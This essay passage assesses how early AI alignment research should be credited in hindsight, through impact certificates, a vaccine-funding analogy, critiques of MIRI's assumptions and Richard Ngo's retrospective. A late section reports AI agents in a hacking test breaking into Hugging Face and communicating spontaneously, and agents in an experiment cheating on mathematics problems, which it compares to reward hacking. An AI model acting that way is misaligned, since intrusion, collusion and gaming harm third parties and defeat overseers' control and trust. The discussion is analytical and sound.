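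This policy excuses individual failures, but not a long run of them. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study of how often such grants succeed, with $1,500 on offer to whoever did it. If every grant has a 10% chance of success and the grants are independent, 20 failures in a row will happen about 12% of the time. Fifty in a row will happen only about 0.5% of the time, so a funder with that record should suspect that its 10% estimate was too optimistic.

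Bets on an architecture are not independent. When language models won, every project that was useful only for other kinds of AI lost its bet at the same time. Fifty unused papers on reinforcement-learning agents may therefore be closer to one failed bet than to 50, and they are much weaker evidence about the judgement of whoever funded them than 50 independent failures would be. It is still fair to ask why one funder or field made the same bet so many times.

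### The vaccines of 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments knowingly paid for vaccines that were unlikely to succeed. Before the first large trial results arrived in November 2020, the US government had made deals for six vaccines, two of each of three types. It was very unlikely that all six would be ready when people needed them, but waiting for the results before building factories would have delayed the vaccines by months.

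The contracts divided the risk differently. Pfizer and BioNTech were to receive $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only after regulators had authorised the vaccine and the companies had delivered it. This was payment for realised value, and Pfizer was rich enough to wait. Sanofi and GSK got a deal worth up to $2.1 billion, more than half of it for development and trials. In December 2020 they announced that their vaccine produced too weak a response in older people, and the delay meant it wasn't ready until long after other vaccines were in use. Few people would call that deal a mistake just because Americans used different vaccines.

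Like Nelson's prototypes, the case supports paying for several options at once, but it's a poor guide to how much credit the unsuccessful options deserve. Researchers tested the vaccine candidates against the disease they were meant for, so a disappointing result was evidence about the vaccine itself. Nobody has tested most early alignment research on the very capable agents it was meant for. A closer comparison would be a government that orders vaccines against three viruses when only one of them will spread. The two unused vaccines might be excellent, but the epidemic would provide no evidence either way.

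The vaccine buyers also knew what they wanted. They could count doses, rely on regulators to judge safety and effectiveness, and use several vaccines if more than one succeeded. No funder in 2015 could have written a contract for "enough alignment research on agents" and known whether a team had delivered it.

### Buying the credit afterwards

Paul Christiano, who argued in 2016 for studying known methods, has also promoted impact certificates as a way to pay researchers by results without making them bear all the risk. An impact certificate is a claim to the credit for a piece of work, which its owner can sell to someone who values the result. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) offered certificates as an option to recipients of his grants.

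In Christiano's example, Alice gets $60,000 for six months of research. Christiano then decides that, in hindsight, he would have been willing to pay $300,000 for her work. She sells him 30% of the credit for $90,000 and uses the money to continue. He would buy at most half the credit, so if he had valued the work at only $100,000, she could have received no more than $50,000 and might not have continued.

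After six months, Christiano would have known what Alice had found, but he would rarely have known which architecture was going to win, and therefore whether anyone was going to need her findings. His price would still have been an estimate of expected value. This seems a sensible compromise, because he would have paid for good work after seeing it, and the later success of language models couldn't have affected the price.

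A larger scheme would add investors. In *Impact Markets*, Scott Alexander describes a charity that needs $1 million to cure malaria in Senegal, a result that would be worth $5 million. Investors fund the charity in return for the certificates. If the project succeeds, a foundation buys the certificates for $5 million, and if it fails, the investors lose their money. The foundation only has to recognise which projects worked, which is easier than predicting their success in advance.

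For the three teams, this would turn the realised-value rule into something like the expected-value rule. Well-informed investors would pay up to 6, 9 and 5 units for the teams' certificates. When architecture A won, the foundation would pay 10 units for team A's certificates and nothing for the others. The investors would have spent 20 units and recovered 10, but they would break even over many such bets. Team B would keep its 9 units even though architecture A won.

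*Impact Markets* notes that without investors, retroactive funding is just a prize, which at best encourages a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway. Early alignment research had no such investors. A foundation that now paid only for work that proved useful would reward the people who developed learning from human preferences and give most of their colleagues nothing.

The main criticism of these markets, made in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, is that people can profit if a risky project turns out well but don't have to pay if it turns out badly. A project with a 10% chance of doing 50 units of good and a 90% chance of doing 20 units of harm does 13 units of harm on average, but its certificates are worth 5 units to an investor because their price can't fall below zero. Anyone who could run the project for less than 5 units would have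 a reason to try. This problem could apply to alignment research too, since it may speed up AI development.

Some supporters of impact markets would cap the final payment at the project's expected value when it began. This would remove the reward for reckless projects that got lucky. But the foundation would then have to estimate the original odds after learning the result, when hindsight bias distorts such estimates. It would also lose the advantage of only having to see what worked.

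### Would it really have mattered?

The main objection to crediting research for anything other than the value it turned out to have is that anyone can claim their failed research would have been important in some other world, and nobody can observe that world to check. This objection would be decisive if people had to take such claims on trust, but critics can test them against the record in four ways.

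An evaluator should first look for a description, written before the outcome, of the world the research was meant for. Someone who can choose that world afterwards will nearly always find one in which their work was vital. A sentence in a published paper is good evidence, as is a dated grant proposal. Karnofsky didn't expect to be able to justify every grant fully in writing, but he wanted Open Philanthropy to publish the main pros and cons it saw and the premises behind its views. Even a short record like that would prevent most rewriting of history.

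To earn credit, the research must also have depended on a world that was probable enough when the work began. There is no fixed threshold, because a very valuable result can justify work that has only a small chance of mattering. The probability should be that of the world the result needs, which is often narrower than the one the paper describes. For example, a proof about a single reinforcement learning algorithm needed that algorithm to win, which was less likely than reinforcement learning winning in general.

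The result must also be good on its own terms. Reviewers can check whether a proof is correct, whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and whether either one solves the intended problem. In 2020, for example, Australia cancelled an order for 51 million doses of a University of Queensland vaccine that had produced a strong immune response in an early trial but caused some people to test falsely positive for HIV. A fair judge could admire much of the science and still agree that Australia should not use the vaccine.

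Finally, the work needed a decent chance of being ready by the deadline in the world it was meant for, which may differ from the deadline in the real one. If text prediction had stalled in 2019, very capable agents might not have arrived until the 2030s, and research on them would have had more years to mature. But a researcher can't assume unlimited time, since almost any promising theory might become useful in a century.

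The last three tests correspond to the parts of a simple estimate:

$$\text{expected value} = P(\text{world}) \times P(\text{ready} \mid \text{world}) \times \text{value if ready}$$

The expected value of a result is its worth in the world where it matters, multiplied by the chance of that world and the chance that the result will be ready. If one of these figures is very low, the expected value is low even when the others are fairly good. A result worth 30 units in a world with a 30% chance has an expected value of 9 if it is certain to be ready, but only 0.45 if it has a 5% chance of being ready.

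*Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper, does fairly well. It clearly described the world it was meant for, one in which people sometimes have to stop reinforcement-learning agents. A 30–50% chance that reinforcement learning would come first is defensible, but the results fitted some of its algorithms better than others, so perhaps half of that should count, or 15–25%. The proofs answered the intended question, and the change to Sarsa was simple enough to try immediately. Orseau and Armstrong can reasonably claim to have made a useful contribution to a future that had a good chance of happening, but not to have solved the problem of switching off powerful agents.

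Logical induction is harder to assess because Soares had promised that MIRI's theory would help whichever kind of AI won, so it can't be credited as preparation for one particular kind. He also hoped the theory would change which kind of AI people built. He said so early enough for it to count, although a handful of researchers had only a small chance of making it happen.

Logical induction is the more impressive of the two results on its own terms. Its weakest point is timing, because someone would still have had to turn an impractical algorithm into a method engineers could use. It deserves a lot of credit as mathematics and a little as an unlikely route to safer AI.

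### Praise, payment and trust

Money is easier to transfer than credit because, as *Impact Markets* observes, credit is partly evidence about a person's abilities. If a biologist invents a malaria drug and sells the certificate to a billionaire, Harvard still won't want the billionaire to chair its biology department. So the rule for deciding whom to pay can differ from the rule for deciding whom to respect or hire.

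Payment is mainly a way to get useful work done. Most researchers can't live on a small chance of a large reward, so it makes sense to pay them in advance according to their project's expected value, perhaps with a bonus for good results. The salary needn't equal that value. *Impact Markets* mentions an AI safety researcher whom large foundations might consider worth $10 million a year but who earns an ordinary six-figure salary. Paying the full amount would make the same research cost more than ten times as much. Researchers who studied agents or formal theory before 2018 mostly received salaries or grants while they worked, so their funders had already taken the risk, and the success of language models doesn't oblige those funders to pay them more.

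People use praise for more than one purpose. They naturally thank team A, whose work protected them, which is fine as long as they don't treat their thanks as a judgement of team B. A prize for research judgement should go to team B, which chose the project with the highest expected value, and a prize for technical work might go to team C.

Anyone deciding whether to trust a researcher with future work should consider all the evidence, including the outcome when it reflects skill. Which evidence matters most depends on the job. A laboratory that needs someone to solve a hard problem should care most about the quality of the researcher's earlier results. A funder who wants someone to choose the next research direction should look at how that person estimated the odds.

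Suppose that, before the outcome was known, two members of team C wrote down why they were working on architecture C. One thought it had about a 10% chance of winning and chose it because hardly anyone else was preparing for it. The other was certain it would win and dismissed the other teams' work as a waste of time. Karnofsky drew a similar distinction between being willing to make unlikely bets and arrogance, which he associated with being sure of one's views and jumping to conclusions. Both researchers did the same work and deserve the same pay, but only the first should choose topics for other people.

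## Do today's verdicts rest on hindsight, and is the outcome final?

Many people have published verdicts on early alignment research since language models became successful, and most of these verdicts mix two kinds of criticism. Outcome criticisms rest on how things turned out, while process criticisms are ones that someone could have made and supported at the time. One test is whether a critic could have written the same sentence in 2016 and pointed to evidence or arguments that already existed. The test requires this support because by 2016 someone had made almost every possible claim about AI.

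### Did formal agent theory assume a readable mind?

Critics often say that MIRI's early theory made three assumptions about advanced AI. The first was that engineers could detach a system's decision process from its knowledge and connect it to a different model of the world. The second was that the decision process would be short enough for people to understand. The third was that as systems became more powerful, their decisions would approach an ideal theory that researchers could write down.

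Language models don't fit this description because they mix knowledge and decision-making in one network. They also learn ideas such as "cause" and "hypothesis" during training, in the same tangled form as everything else they learn.

Part of this criticism was possible in 2016, when neural networks were already hard to read and were behind most of the period's successes. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had also proved in 2006 that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. So nobody could expect a short, readable program to predict everything, although the proof concerns the worst cases and real-world sequences may be easier to predict.

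AlphaGo, the most famous AI system of 2016, partly fitted MIRI's assumptions. Its neural networks suggested moves and evaluated positions, and a hand-written search procedure used these to choose a move. An engineer could replace the networks and keep the search. A critic in 2016 therefore had good evidence that most of a system's knowledge would be unreadable. There was much less evidence that it would have no separate decision procedure until language models succeeded without one.

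MIRI's researchers mostly hoped to understand how a system learns and chooses, not everything it knows. GPT-3 exposes a weakness in this hope, because its training procedure is short and well understood, yet nobody could work out from it how the trained model would behave. Image-recognition networks had already raised the same problem by 2016, so this criticism concerns the researchers' reasoning at the time and doesn't rely on hindsight.

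*Agent foundations*, a defence of the mathematical approach by someone who works on it, argues that researchers can't experiment on the powerful agents they study, because these don't exist yet and would be extremely dangerous if they did. MIRI made much the same case in 2014, so the defence doesn't rely on hindsight. Its weakness is that almost no evidence from today's systems could count against it, so it's hard to tell good theory from bad in the meantime.

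Other defenders compare the work to software security. It is much easier to prove a program secure if its writers used only methods that make proofs possible than to prove an arbitrary program secure afterwards. Even a tiny program can be very hard to analyze. One example starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have tried for decades to prove that every starting number eventually leads to 1, without success. A network with 175 billion parameters may well contain something even harder to analyze. This was a good argument in 2016 for wanting a different kind of AI, but it could make people safer only if AI companies accepted the restrictions on how they built their systems.

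### Did MIRI's argument need AI to be bad at language?

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote an essay about a machine that grants wishes too literally. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the machine throws her out of the building. The person also wanted her alive and unhurt, among many other things, but didn't include any of this in the wish.

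Today's language models usually know what such a wish means, and some critics conclude that MIRI's case for worrying about AI rested on a mistake. MIRI's staff reply that they always distinguished knowing what people want from trying to bring it about. A 2017 version of MIRI's agenda supports them, since it warned that working out the intended goals isn't enough and that a system must also be built to pursue them.

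Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) made a more careful criticism. Barnett agreed that MIRI never expected advanced AI to misunderstand human values. But he argued that MIRI had expected it to be hard to produce a usable function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would and, separately, to make an AI care about maximising that function. A system can understand values without supplying such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, generally gives reasonable answers when asked which outcomes are good. Barnett thought this showed that producing the function was easier than MIRI had claimed.

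He supported his account with documents from the time. In 2016, Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and he called this fairly realistic for fictional AI. He also said that much of the critical work was in designing a good way for AI to learn values.

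MIRI also expected AI to master language late. In 2010 a commenter wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Rob Bensinger of MIRI has since admitted that he and Yudkowsky didn't predict that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for instance before it matched people at general science.

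Barnett is probably right that MIRI treated both steps as hard. But the criticism that MIRI failed to foresee early language ability rests mainly on the outcome. The best public hint that predicting text could teach a network about people was the sentiment neuron of April 2017, and even its discoverers had doubts. If MIRI had been very confident that language would come late, that would have been a fault in its process. The 2010 exchange hints at such confidence, but the evidence is one approving comment that doesn't give a probability.

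A better criticism of MIRI's reasoning process concerns its frequent argument that alignment is hard because human values are complex. As Barnett points out, this complexity mostly shows that people can't write their values down by hand, not that a machine can't learn them. In its own agenda, MIRI compared the problem to recognising cats, which is nearly impossible to program directly but possible to teach by example. Anyone could therefore have noticed in 2016 that complexity alone was weak evidence of difficulty.

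At least one alignment researcher was more optimistic early on, repeatedly predicting in blog posts between 2014 and 2020 that AI would be good at judging what people approve of long before it became catastrophically dangerous. The researcher also recalls expecting by 2017 that training from human feedback would work well on language models. The posts are much better evidence than the recollection because readers can check their dates.

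### Richard Ngo's retrospective

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and now studies agent foundations, published the first parts of a long, mostly critical history of the field in 2026. He acknowledges that his conclusions favour agent foundations, but says he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo accepts that Christiano was right to expect AI to advance through known methods, but he does not think this vindicates Christiano's research strategy. Christiano had presented work on known methods as an alternative to understanding intelligence. According to Ngo, Christiano overlooked the possibility that companies would build AI without understanding it and that researchers would then use a theory of intelligence to align it.

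This point could have been made before GPT-3, so it is a criticism of the reasoning at the time rather than of the outcome. Soares claimed in 2015 that MIRI's theory would help regardless of the AI's architecture. But a strategy that could work isn't necessarily promising, and Daniel Dewey gave even a mature theory only about a 10% chance of helping.

Ngo's more serious charge is that alignment researchers sped up AI development. Learning from human feedback began with research on agents and helped produce ChatGPT, whose launch in late 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about making AI more capable would have done much the same engineering.

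Many critics say early research on agents was useless for language models, while Ngo objects that some of it was too useful. Both judge the same research by the same outcome. In 2017 a critic could have warned that a method for making AI do what people want would also make the AI easier to sell. The size of the effect was much harder to foresee and is still disputed. Christiano thinks training ChatGPT on examples of good conversations would have had a similar effect. Ngo answers that labellers preferred a small model trained with human feedback to the far larger GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues made that comparison with the original GPT-3, so it doesn't show how well a large model trained only on good examples would have done.

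Ngo also criticises a common argument for speeding up AI, that making the easy improvements now leaves fewer for a dangerous jump later. The argument works only if something, such as the supply of hardware, will limit later progress. Ngo says people used it to defend speeding up whichever part of AI development they favoured, until hardly anything remained to act as the limit. He sees this as part of a wider habit of treating an outcome as inevitable and then helping to bring it about. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to him, quotes his name for this habit, "jumping down the slippery slope". Critics could have made this objection at the time too, but it applies mainly to decisions about language models after 2018, not to the earlier choice of research topics.

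Ngo thinks Open Philanthropy should have given MIRI far more money, mainly because MIRI saw the importance of general AI years before almost anyone else. That is real evidence of good judgement, but MIRI could still have been wrong about how to prevent the danger. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million, eight times as much as it gave MIRI, which Ngo attributes partly to a preference for prestigious institutions. People could have objected to the difference as soon as Open Philanthropy announced the grants.

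Wei Dai replied that Ngo was too generous to MIRI. MIRI had intended a small team, perhaps with only one philosopher, to build a self-improving AI that shared human values, and Dai argued that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for that attempt. When Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still held the plan by then, Dai cited statements from around 2013, the absence of a clear retraction, and a later conversation with someone who had worked at MIRI. The statements are good evidence of the plan in 2013, but the rest is fairly weak evidence that MIRI still held it in 2016. Dai had objected to the plan in its early years, though, when most of his community supported it, so his objection can't come from hindsight.

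Another reply came from an early contributor to formal agent theory. A well-known paper on cooperation between programs credits this person with its main result. The contributor sees little connection between the theory and the AI systems being built now, and values it mainly as very enjoyable mathematics and philosophy. Researchers usually have reasons to exaggerate how useful their own field is, so this opinion deserves some weight. But it concerns the theory's usefulness today, and someone who shares it could still think the attempt was sensible in 2014.

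### When is "it was obvious" evidence?

Critics often add that a mistake was obvious at the time. One wrote that MIRI's original plan would seem wildly optimistic in hindsight and should have seemed so at the time. This may be true, but the claim alone is weak evidence, because hindsight bias leads people to call things obvious even when they weren't.

Suppose 90% of critics would call a mistake obvious if it had been obvious at the time, and 60% would do so if it hadn't. Someone who was 50% confident that the mistake had been obvious should become only 60% confident after hearing a critic say so. Now suppose the critic instead produces a 2016 document explaining the objection. If such documents exist for 60% of obvious mistakes and 10% of the others, the same person's confidence should rise from 50% to about 86%.

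People can be just as careless when they accuse others of hindsight. Open Philanthropy's reviewers objected in 2016 that long-run guarantees reveal little about how a system behaves today. Anyone could have seen from an equation published in 1992 that reinforcement learning needn't produce an agent that wants reward. Dismissing these objections as hindsight would excuse errors that had nothing to do with the rise of language models.

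A critic who thinks of an objection only after seeing the outcome may still be right that researchers should have thought of it earlier. When the critic raised the objection matters less than when the evidence for it became available. Defenders who say that nobody could have known are also making a claim about the past, and they should have to support it in the same way as critics who say that everybody should have known.

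### Has language modelling really won?

In 2022, reinforcement learning was a fairly light final stage of training that made language models more helpful. Developers now use much more of it. The model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as writing a program that has to pass tests, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Developers also let these models browse the web, run programs and work for hours with little supervision, which makes them agents in the ordinary sense.

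In the odds reconstructed earlier for 2012 to 2018, a system counted as text prediction if it got most of its abilities from learning to predict text. Today's models probably still meet that definition. But if future systems get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning, someone who expected agents to come first could reasonably claim to have been at least half right.

Some prominent researchers expect a different approach to overtake language models. Yann LeCun, who compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake in 2016, still thinks human-level AI will have to learn from the real world and not mainly from text. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that language models imitate people and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. Both men expect something close to their own research to win. LeCun's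 record on this question is also mixed. As late as 2024 he said language models couldn't solve problems they hadn't been trained on, a claim that is now very hard to defend.

People also disagree about how much today's systems reveal about future ones. Thane Ruthenis argued in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) that experiments on current models and the older theoretical worries are largely about different things, so they conflict less than people think. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) draws a more optimistic lesson from language models. It argues that some earlier concerns don't apply to them and guesses that alignment work is about 10–20% done.

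In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis questions whether reinforcement learning on checkable problems will lead to superhuman mathematics in general. He describes AI's mathematical results so far as extremely laborious constructions from known methods. He includes a recent result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, even though no human had found it despite a $1 million prize. Since these systems have gone beyond what people had managed on some hard problems, his doubt is about whether they can produce new concepts.

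If Sutton is right, people in the 2030s may admire the agent research of 2016, but if LeCun is right, they may see both agents trained on games and models trained on text as detours.

### Old worries in new systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that the agents' spontaneous communication with one another was one of the most worrying parts of the incident. Clark thinks such communication helps AI systems band together and could make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals. The same issue describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems and some started to cheat.

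The cheating resembles the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, and the break-in fits their warning that more autonomous systems could do damage before anyone had time to correct them. The match is partial because most of the early work was about a single agent rather than a group whose members communicate. Still, the incidents are evidence that the researchers had picked real problems.

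The incidents are not evidence that the earlier research helped prevent such failures, because people can predict a failure correctly without doing anything to prevent it. To show that the research helped, someone would have to identify a safeguard that came from it and show that failures are rarer or less harmful where developers use that safeguard. The attack on Hugging Face happened ten years after the warning, and nothing about the attack shows that it would have been worse without the paper.

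### Verdicts that change with the date

Opinions about alignment can change within months. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job in December because he thought current methods were enough to keep AI under control. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Later in the year, after several hacking incidents, Ngo thought it bizarre to say that technical safety work had become surprisingly good.

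People should change their estimates of a present danger when they get new evidence. But a decision made in 2016 should be judged by what the person knew then, which later events can't change. Someone who judges only by results might ignore what a researcher knew when choosing to study reinforcement-learning agents that year.

| Year of the verdict | Recent event | How the choice looks |
|---|---|---|
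| 2017 | AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go without human games | Far-sighted |
| 2020 | GPT-3 learned new tasks from a few typed examples | A bet on the wrong kind of AI |
| 2022 | OpenAI used a method developed on agents to make GPT-3 follow instructions | Useful, perhaps by luck |
| 2026 | Language models acting as agents broke into a company during a test | Far-sighted again |

The researcher made one decision on one body of evidence, so it can't have been a good decision in 2017, a bad one in 2020 and a good one again in 2026. The verdicts changed with the news. A newly discovered document from 2016 could justify a different verdict if it showed that the researcher had ignored a strong argument for language models, but the table contains no evidence of that kind.

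The outcome still gives a little evidence of the researcher's skill as a forecaster. In the earlier example of a hard question, the judge's estimate ended at 47% after a miss and 60% after a success, so reversing the outcome should move the estimate by only 13 percentage points. Someone who moves from contempt to admiration is either treating the question as much easier than it was or rewarding luck.

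Waiting for a final result wouldn't solve the problem, because people may never all agree that one kind of AI has won, and defenders of formal theory can always reply that the powerful agents they study haven't arrived yet. By contrast, most of the evidence about what people knew in 2016 is already available, and most of the people who wrote it are still around to answer questions.
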